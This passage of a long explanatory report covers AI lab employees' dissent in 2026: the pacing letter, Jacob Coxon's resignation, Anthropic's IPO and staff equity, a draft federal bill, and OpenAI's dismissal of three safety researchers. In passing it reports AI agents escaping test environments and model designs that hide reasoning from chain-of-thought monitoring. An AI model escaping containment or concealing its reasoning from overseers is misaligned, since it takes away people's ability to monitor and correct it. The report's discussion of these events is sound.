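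Nate Soares, who wants a worldwide halt, welcomed the letter as progress but thought it played down the danger. He began with its first sentence, in which the signatories wrote that AI could help create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed about it in that way.

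Soares also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks", which he thought people would read differently. The public might think of models that break out of a test environment and hack a company, while many signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. He doubted that "security measures" and "oversight" would do much against AI that was rapidly improving itself, and thought that listing them made the problem sound solvable by ordinary methods. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

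Mowshowitz agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's sentence, but he thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers a lot of signatures. He considered the ambiguity deliberate and worthwhile, because it let people support the request without accepting any particular estimate of the danger. He also thought "pace" was a good choice because it did not commit anyone to a pause. Soares saw the reference to "work already underway" as an attempt to pretend that the companies had the situation under control, while Mowshowitz read it as a pitch to the White House.

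An earlier statement suggests that blunt language does not always drive away prominent people. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* named "the risk of extinction from AI" in its only sentence, and Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed. It was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. But its signatories asked only that the risk be made a global priority. The 2026 organisers wanted a policy from the US government, and it may be harder to get a thousand employees to agree on both an alarming description and a policy. Nobody tested a stronger text, so Mowshowitz's estimate of how much support it would have lost is a guess, though a reasonable one.

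The letter's broad wording makes the total number of signatures hard to interpret. The total doesn't show how many lab employees would publicly say that stopping would be better, which Soares and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had earlier disagreed about. Nanda had said he would be shocked if more than 50 did. He signed this letter himself and called having the option to change pace "obviously good".

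### What signatories added in their own words

Seventy of the launch-day signatories published comments, and several went much further than the letter. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned AI at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". David Clyde, who helps train OpenAI's models, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Luke Bennett, a technical manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down".

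Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry was trying to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to keep them under control. She called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do", especially without international rules, but did not single out Anthropic. Swante Scholz of Google came closer to open dissent when he wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", which he thought made catastrophe much more likely.

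Other signatories were more cautious than the letter. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and said it might never be needed. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a pause would put AI under the control of a few people. He signed because he thought a mechanism invented during a crisis would be bad.

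Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. The comments show that some signatories did want one, but not how common stronger views were. Only about 6% of signatories wrote a comment, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to write one. Each comment appeared under a notice that it was personal and did not necessarily represent any company's views.

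### Whether signing was dissent

Most signatories were not opposing their employers. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work, as Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. It publicly supported the petition on launch day. OpenAI said that the world might one day need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Employees of either company who signed were supporting something close to its official position.

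Some critics thought the signatories were addressing the wrong people. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). That complaint applies much more to Amodei than to an engineer, who cannot stop anything alone. It also doesn't address the signatories' argument that a company would fall behind if it stopped. But the letter put no direct pressure on any employer, unlike the OpenAI staff letter of November 2023, whose signatories threatened to leave.

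The differences between companies fit the idea that staff speak out in large numbers only where management agrees with them. The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, where the chief executive also signed. Google told Metz and Ghaffary only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. But the differences could also arise because Anthropic attracts people who are worried about AI, or because the petition began to circulate at Anthropic and OpenAI.

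Meta is a better test because its chief executive publicly took the opposite position. On the day of the launch, Mark Zuckerberg said that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values". His opposition did not stop sixty-two Meta employees from signing, most of them by name, though they were a tiny fraction of the company's staff and had the protection of their chief scientist's signature.

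The more hopeful interpretation is that senior signatures made it safe for employees to reveal worries they already had. The falling share of anonymous signatures supports this. Four of the five current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter withheld their names, as did about half of the signatories counted early in the February campaign and 24% in July. At Google, where management had not endorsed the letter, roughly a third of signatories were anonymous, compared with about a quarter at Anthropic and fewer than a fifth at OpenAI. Meta fits the pattern less well, because only around a fifth of its signatories withheld their names.

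Fear of the employer cannot explain all of this anonymity. More than 100 people at Anthropic withheld their names from a letter that their chief executive had signed. They may have been worried about a future employer, hostile strangers online or the US government.

Some signatories said they wanted to correct people's guesses about one another's views. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that AI developers may need ways to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, wrote that people at different labs, and in China and the United States, can coordinate once they all see that the others also want to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit agreement, became substantially more optimistic about the world's choices, partly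 because of the letter. If he had underestimated the support inside the labs, some employees there probably had too.

The timing does not show whether employees were willing to sign before their managers approved. OpenAI and Anthropic had not commented publicly when journalists first reported that staff were circulating the petition, so the early signatories joined before the endorsements. But Anthropic's position was already public, and OpenAI employees may have known that their company was helping with the text. The letter is good evidence that many lab employees fear how fast AI might advance, but much weaker evidence that they would have said so if their managers had objected.

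### What followed

The signatories asked for help from the Trump administration, which had shown little interest in international rules. The Next Web reported that administration officials had argued such rules would hobble the United States against China, although this stance might be softening. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Other critics suspected the big labs of wanting rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

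The day after the launch, Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development. Congressman Ted Lieu connected the letter to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". Anything governments did between then and December is hard to attribute to the letter, because the Hugging Face attack and the companies' own lobbying also pushed governments in the same direction.

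By 4 September, the labs had not agreed on a way to slow down together. That day, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on them to immediately establish a joint framework for pacing development. The July signatories had asked Washington to support an international effort, but the lawmakers wanted the companies to act themselves. Schulman had also wanted labs to begin voluntarily. Competition law is one obstacle, which Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned in her comment, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it.

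Several named signatories later showed that they had more serious disagreements with their employers. Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left Google over its military work, and OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak in October. Jacob Coxon had signed far down the list of Anthropic's signatories without adding a comment. In September he resigned and issued a far starker warning of his own.

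## Jacob Coxon's resignation and Anthropic's stock market listing

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, six weeks after the Pacing the Frontier letter came out, and accused his last two employers of "gambling with our lives". Three colleagues publicly backed parts of his warning while still working at the company. In November, Anthropic's shares began trading, making nearly all its staff millionaires on paper. Together, the two events help show how money affects what lab employees are willing to say.

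### What Coxon said

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Unlike Jan Leike or Mrinank Sharma, he was not a safety researcher. In seven posts on X, he wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly.

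Coxon wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas staff at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He had moved to Anthropic for its reputation on safety and found its efforts sincere, according to *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Reporter.gr's account of his interview with The Wall Street Journal. But he had concluded that no company could develop AI responsibly without government intervention or a slowdown across the industry.

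Coxon told Madison Mills of Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected the company to do so later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Zoë Hitzig's warning about advertisements in ChatGPT was also a forecast rather than a report of wrongdoing.

One of his posts describes preference falsification almost exactly. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but "express fear privately" (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). He asked researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions". He thought slowing the race might require agreements between the companies or a temporary ban on some improvements in AI's abilities.

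### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

The people Coxon described as privately afraid could read his claim and easily contradict it if it was false. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), replied the next day, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

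Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, also posted a thread, and stressed that he spoke only for himself. Nolan reports that Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *I Agree With Jacob*, a personal blog post by paddo (2026), reports that Marks and a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

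Anthropic did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). It later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". On 13 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on CNN that he and Coxon agreed far more than they disagreed. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei had called on the industry to pace its progress, but wrote that this did not mean halting model training. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, so paddo concluded that the two men agreed about the danger but not about what to do.

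Agreement from people who stay is more convincing than another resignation. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months by his own account, and critics said it was even less. He also didn't work on alignment, so a sceptic could say he had misread his colleagues. That objection doesn't apply to Hubinger, who runs the research in question.

Dissent from a current employee also affects colleagues differently from a resignation. When Leike left OpenAI, an employee with similar doubts learned that someone who shared them was no longer there. From Hubinger's reply, Anthropic's staff learned that a senior person held this view, had said so under his own name and was still around to talk to. They would also see what happened to him afterwards, and so what they risked by speaking. In Granovetter's terms, Coxon acted first, and the people with the next-lowest thresholds were still employees when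 they joined in.

Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which each person who reveals a hidden view makes it easier for the next to do so. If so, it was small, since three people are less than 0.1% of the roughly 5,300 who worked at Anthropic that month. More than 500 of their colleagues had signed the much milder letter in July, and most of them do not seem to have followed Coxon.

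The three also endorsed his description of the danger more clearly than his accusation that Anthropic was irresponsible. Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, so putting the chance of human extinction above 10% hardly challenged their boss. Hubinger went further than company publicity usually does when he wrote that there was no plan for superintelligence, which was a brave thing to post about an employer preparing to sell shares.

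Two of OpenAI's safety staff also agreed, writing in a personal capacity that the labs should slow down. Paddo counts the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as agreeing too. He wrote that this was "a time that calls for extreme caution", but Reporter.gr quotes those words in a passage on industry leaders' warnings about cyberattacks, so he may not have been responding to Coxon.

### The shares Coxon gave up

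Anthropic's staff have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, Coxon told Axios, and he left two months short of that. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He has not said publicly what the shares would have been worth. He still had a financial interest in the industry through his OpenAI equity, but a warning that AI might kill everyone was unlikely to make that equity more valuable.

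An employee who timed an objection around money would wait for their shares first. Coxon would have reached six months of employment in early November, and Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. If he had waited about ten weeks, he could probably have sold some of his shares at the listing and then published the same seven posts. His decision not to wait is good evidence that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence about his colleagues, because employees waiting for their shares to vest are as silent as those with no objections.

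### What the listing made Anthropic's staff worth

Anthropic first sold shares to the public at $83 each in an initial public offering (IPO). The sale totaled $81 billion and valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The price rose 17% on the first day and fell 8.5% on the second, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). That left it near $89.

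A firm that tracks shares in private companies estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 staff, or 96%, held stakes worth more than $1 million at the offering price. Up to 2,800 held more than $10 million and about 600 more than $100 million, by the same estimates, which CNN reported and 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026) relays in Bulgarian. The firm's founder said that very few people had been leaving Anthropic, and that knowing what they would miss had "definitely" deterred them. Turnover could also have been low because staff liked working there.

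He added that the date someone joined matters more than rank. A junior employee who joined in 2023 may well be richer than an executive hired in 2026. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its present staff joined less than two years ago. If their shares vest evenly over four years, as is common in the industry, more than half of each person's first grant is still unvested.

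Staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day, and they can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results in early 2027. After that, most of them will need a 10b5-1 plan, a written commitment to sell a given number of shares at a set price and date. American regulators require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 for many employees. Companies normally impose such plans only on senior people. The seven co-founders have to keep most of their shares for a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*.

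Suppose an engineer called Nadia joined in November 2024 with a grant of 40,000 shares that vests evenly over four years. At the listing she has earned 20,000 of them, worth $1.66 million at $83 each, and the other 20,000, worth the same, have yet to vest. If the limits on selling apply to the shares she has earned, she could sell 2,000 on the first day for $166,000 and another 7,000 after the first results for $581,000, if the price holds. She would have to wait for a plan to sell the remaining 11,000.

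If Nadia criticises Anthropic and it dismisses her, she keeps the shares she has earned and loses the rest. If she puts the chance of dismissal at 5%, her expected loss is $83,000, which someone in her position might accept for a cause she cared about. At 50%, it is $830,000. Waiting is also always tempting, because each month she stays brings her another 833 shares, worth about $69,000, on top of her salary. She will have no natural date to speak out until November 2028, and by then the company will probably have given her a new grant.

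The effect of her criticism on the share price matters much less to Nadia herself. If she somehow lowered the price by 1%, she would lose about $17,000 on the shares she has earned. But each of the 600 or so colleagues with more than $100 million in shares would lose over $1 million on paper, and she eats lunch with some of them.

That worry may be exaggerated. Hubinger published his estimate of the risk of human extinction ten weeks before the listing. Anthropic then devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, and warned that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Investors still asked for several times as many shares as were on sale, at a price above the range Anthropic had first suggested. General warnings do not seem to have deterred them. An employee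 who revealed that a best-selling model was unsafe to use might do more damage.

### What staff of a listed company may say

American securities law does not stop an engineer from saying that her listed employer is reckless. It mainly restricts unpublished information that could move the share price. A company that gives such information to some investors must give it to everyone, but that rule applies to executives and others who speak to investors for the company. Ordinary staff may not trade on inside information or pass it to others for personal gain. An engineer who publicly posted a secret test result would mainly be breaking her confidentiality agreement, as she would have been before the listing. If she sold her shares before posting it, she could face much more serious trouble for insider trading.

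Companies preparing to list also tend to ask staff to say little publicly, because the law limits how they may promote their shares outside the prospectus. Anthropic had confidentially filed its first papers in June, so Hubinger and Marks posted during this quiet period. Other employees may have been more cautious.

A listing also gives employees a new protection. Federal law forbids a listed company to retaliate against staff who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders, whether they tell a manager or a federal agency. If a lab told investors that it tested every model for biological risks and then skipped the tests, an employee could report it for deceiving investors, even if no AI law applied. But the more risks a company discloses in its prospectus, the less its employees can report as fraud. Anthropic has already told investors that its models could develop too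 quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

The preset sale plans may even help staff learn more. They are partly meant to let executives discuss sensitive business matters with employees, who can't trade on what they hear.

### Investors, shares and orders to keep quiet

Money might keep lab staff silent in several ways. Investors might press executives to move fast, employees might protect their own shares, or somebody might order the staff to keep quiet. The evidence for each is very different.

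Anthropic's new shareholders cannot easily remove its leaders, because the founders hold a special share that will let them largely run the company, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power and had $131 billion on hand, so its executives will need investors' goodwill for a long time. They also told investors, on Mowshowitz's reading, that the company would lose to its rivals unless it got AI to improve itself. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI".

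Even so, on 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help build better ones. Investors evidently hadn't made a delay impossible, but a few weeks is a mild test of their patience, and nobody knows how they would react to a delay of a year.

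Employees can feel pressure from their own shares without anyone mentioning it. Nadia can work out for herself what she would lose, and no executive has to know that she has done so. This pressure could plausibly affect thousands of people, but it is very hard to demonstrate in any individual case.

No public evidence shows that an investor or manager told Anthropic's staff not to discuss the dangers of AI, and the three who backed Coxon did so while the company was preparing its listing. An order to keep quiet would usually leave evidence, such as a contract, an email or a witness. OpenAI gave such an order in its exit agreements from 2019 to 2024, and journalists obtained the documents. Anthropic did tell some of its banks to put no more than four people on the deal, probably for fear of leaks, but that limit applied to bankers.

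### Researchers who can afford to speak

Many Anthropic employees will be able to afford to lose their jobs once they have sold some shares. If the 2,800 people with more than $10 million each could sell 45% of their holdings by early 2027, each would have at least $4.5 million before tax, or less if some of their shares haven't vested. So if fear of losing money has kept many of them quiet, Anthropic's staff should criticize the company more from about the spring of 2027. A rise in resignations alone wouldn't show that this fear had kept them quiet, since some people stop working when they become rich.

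The best researchers also have the advantage of being hard to replace. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported on 2 October that competition for talent had pushed the pay of the most sought-after few into the hundreds of millions of dollars. They also had favourable vesting schedules and loose rules on what they could post on X. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. Investors and researchers can therefore push a company in the same direction, at least while talent is scarce.

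Curi gives examples of this influence at OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. It recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

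Some of this may exaggerate the researchers' influence, which they have reason to overstate. OpenAI said it debates a lot internally but that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policy. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to a political backlash and to recent safety incidents. By then the executives expected some regulation whatever happened and wanted to shape it. Brockman's donation is the most persuasive example of the researchers' influence, because they had objected specifically to that group and he then stopped his payment to it.

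Few people have this kind of power. A company that would do a great deal to keep a famous scientist may do nothing for an ordinary engineer with the same opinion. OpenAI dismissed three employees the day before Curi's article appeared. Those with the most leverage also tend to have direct access to executives, so they have the least need to object in public.

Anthropic has a financial interest in what its staff think of the company. Its prospectus lists failing to keep key staff as a risk to investors. In June, Semafor observed in *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* that the company's disputes with the White House had mostly improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks AI companies are scared that their employees will decide they are working for "the bad guys".

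### The draft bill that staff had no chance to oppose

Employees can't use this bargaining power if they don't know what their company is doing. On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft federal law on frontier AI. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

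Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could halt the model. An order would lapse after 45 days unless the department proved its case again, Wiblin explained. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks, accept independent evaluation and maintain whistleblower protections. In return, the law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports. Those rules include parts of California's SB 53.

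Wiblin considered the draft "really wrong-headed" because it would leave one department and one court to stop a reckless company. He also objected that Anthropic had promoted it privately, in a way that made it very hard for insiders or outsiders to oppose. Mowshowitz thought the terms were bad and the decision to circulate them troubling. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, however, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had done, though weaker than a competing bill in the House of Representatives (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*).

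Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had openly advocated for months into legal language. Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices because lawmakers wanted to see the ideas written as a bill. Cimino agreed that the draft could be improved and promised to rewrite the section on state law, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, but Wiblin says Amodei saw this as a communication problem.

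Cimino's defence is partly fair. Companies often show lawmakers a draft before they publish it, and any employee could have read the broader proposals. But the public position was easier to support than the draft. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", and the argument in October was about whether this law was strong enough to justify overriding the states, which employees could not judge without reading the draft.

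It isn't publicly known how many of Anthropic's staff had seen the draft before Politico did. Those who hadn't could not have signed a petition against it or argued with the policy team, so we can't infer what they thought from their silence up to 16 October. The leak informed everyone at once, and each employee could assume that colleagues had read the news too. Wiblin then appealed to people inside Anthropic to say that the proposal was bad.

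On 30 November, in the essay that announced the training delay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" on safety rules, with states free to go further in most areas. This position differs greatly from the October draft. Staff may have pushed him towards it, but nobody has said so publicly, and he had other reasons to change his position. Outside critics had attacked the draft for weeks, and Democrats, who have mostly resisted weakening state AI laws, had just won both houses of Congress.

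## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety and alignment teams who had openly voiced alarm about AI. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The three called the accusation a pretext and said the company was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and most of the researchers' former colleagues probably can't either, though they now have to decide what they can safely say.

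### What the three were working on

Many of the most capable AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this "chain of thought" to check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to do this. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

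By the summer of 2026, people at AI companies were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. The Wall Street Journal's main account, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes how Balesni tried to prevent such designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. His approach was close to Neel Nanda's advice a year earlier that lab staff circulate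 memos instead of making public statements.

Korbak worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spend six days in its offices, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak was their technical contact, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

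Wang managed research programmes and had signed the Pacing the Frontier letter. The three later wrote that she had coined the term "pacing", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. While at OpenAI, Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans.

### The leak investigation

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried that companies might start racing to build models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks, OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating the leak.

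Security officers called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The officers found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

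| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he had communicated with METR | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | The three had mishandled information in other ways too |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem |

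Wang said OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September and reported it immediately.

All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. They also denied being The Information's source in a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, published on 8 October. Korbak believed the company had really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni thought OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

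Balesni later allowed for a less sinister explanation, saying that part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once. In a public note on 9 October, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They gave no further details, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. The full note appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers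 after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

The research leaders praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas and agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had to keep its models open to monitoring. They also said the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

OpenAI has a commercial reason to guard its model designs, because they could help a rival catch up. Anthropic also tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR. People who care about safety can still break a company's rules on sharing information, by accident or because they think outsiders need to know.

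Balesni and Korbak feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it had not done so when the Journal's account appeared later that October. OpenAI announced that it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### What outsiders can check

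Neither side disputes that some of the three used disappearing messages, or that OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR. They disagree about why OpenAI dismissed the researchers and whether anyone mishandled sensitive information. Outsiders cannot judge whether anyone did, because OpenAI has not publicly identified the information or said who received it. Any messages that have disappeared are unavailable as evidence for either side.

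An honest leak investigation might have led to Balesni and Korbak, even though dismissing three prominent advocates of safety on the same day may look suspicious. Both talked to outside researchers as part of their job, so they had more opportunities than most employees to break a rule about outside contact. Wang's case is odder, because the reason she says OpenAI gave her had nothing to do with METR. But investigators looking for a leak can come across an unrelated violation, and OpenAI says there was more to the case than the three have described.

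The three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and this counts more heavily against the company. OpenAI could have told each of them privately what it had found without making it public. Its lawyers may have advised against this, as employers' lawyers often do. But OpenAI's account is weaker evidence because documents cast doubt on its executives' explanation of the exit agreements in 2024.

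### How a justified dismissal can silence others

A chilling effect occurs when employees stay silent because of what they saw happen to a colleague who spoke up. It depends on what they believe about the colleague's dismissal, and they may never learn the truth. Even if OpenAI has conclusive proof of serious misconduct by all three researchers, colleagues who have not seen it know only that three outspoken people went into meetings and lost their jobs.

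An unclear rule makes the effect much larger. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and Korbak was working with Greenblatt on the Hugging Face logs. But the investigators treated Greenblatt as a suspected leaker. Talking to him could apparently be part of an employee's job or a reason for dismissal, depending on the subject and the app used.

Suppose an OpenAI researcher talks to METR's staff 50 times a year. If she knows exactly which subjects OpenAI forbids, she can avoid them and keep talking to METR. If she doesn't, she may think that each conversation has a 2% chance of crossing a line that could get her fired. By that estimate, her chance of crossing it at least once in the year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. She might reasonably stop talking to METR altogether, although on average only one of the 50 conversations would have been a problem.

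In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Anthropic did roughly this when it gave METR's staff access to its offices and internal systems that October. It told employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees can follow such a rule without guessing, even if they think it is too strict.

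The news also reached everyone at OpenAI at about the same time. Curi wrote the next day that the company had signalled limits to how much dissent it would tolerate. Even an employee who wasn't frightened could assume that her colleagues had read such reports and would be more careful. She would then expect fewer of them to join her if she objected, and so have a reason to stay silent too.

The phone searches may also discourage the private conversations in which people with doubts find one another. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and Ilya Sutskever used them in 2023 to send the board his memos about Altman. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI cited disappearing messages as a reason for dismissal, so staff may now worry that just using them will look like a sign of guilt.

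### Signs of fear among colleagues

Korbak told the Journal that his former colleagues had told him they had become afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company, though frightened colleagues would be more likely to confide in him than in a reporter. The three wrote in their letter that employees were "now unclear on where they stand", quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

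Several former employees spoke up. Pamela Mishkin told lab staff that their employers could fire them at any moment and break promises about how they would use the staff's research. Girish Sastry wrote that OpenAI had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted both on his blog, thezvi, but reported that current OpenAI employees had not commented.

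Three Anthropic employees had publicly backed Jacob Coxon within days of his resignation, but he left by choice, so they could agree with him without challenging a decision by their managers. An OpenAI employee who defended the three dismissed researchers would have been accusing her managers of lying, probably without having seen the evidence. Some OpenAI employees may have kept quiet out of fear, and others because they believed the company or felt they knew too little to judge.

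Better evidence would be a count of how often OpenAI's safety staff talked to outside groups before and after 1 October, but nobody appears to have published one. Silence could do serious harm. Two days before the dismissals, The New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had raised concerns with executives about security and the monitoring of models before some of the company's agents escaped from their test environments, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. If employees stop raising such concerns, executives will have less chance to prevent another escape.

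### Two earlier dismissals

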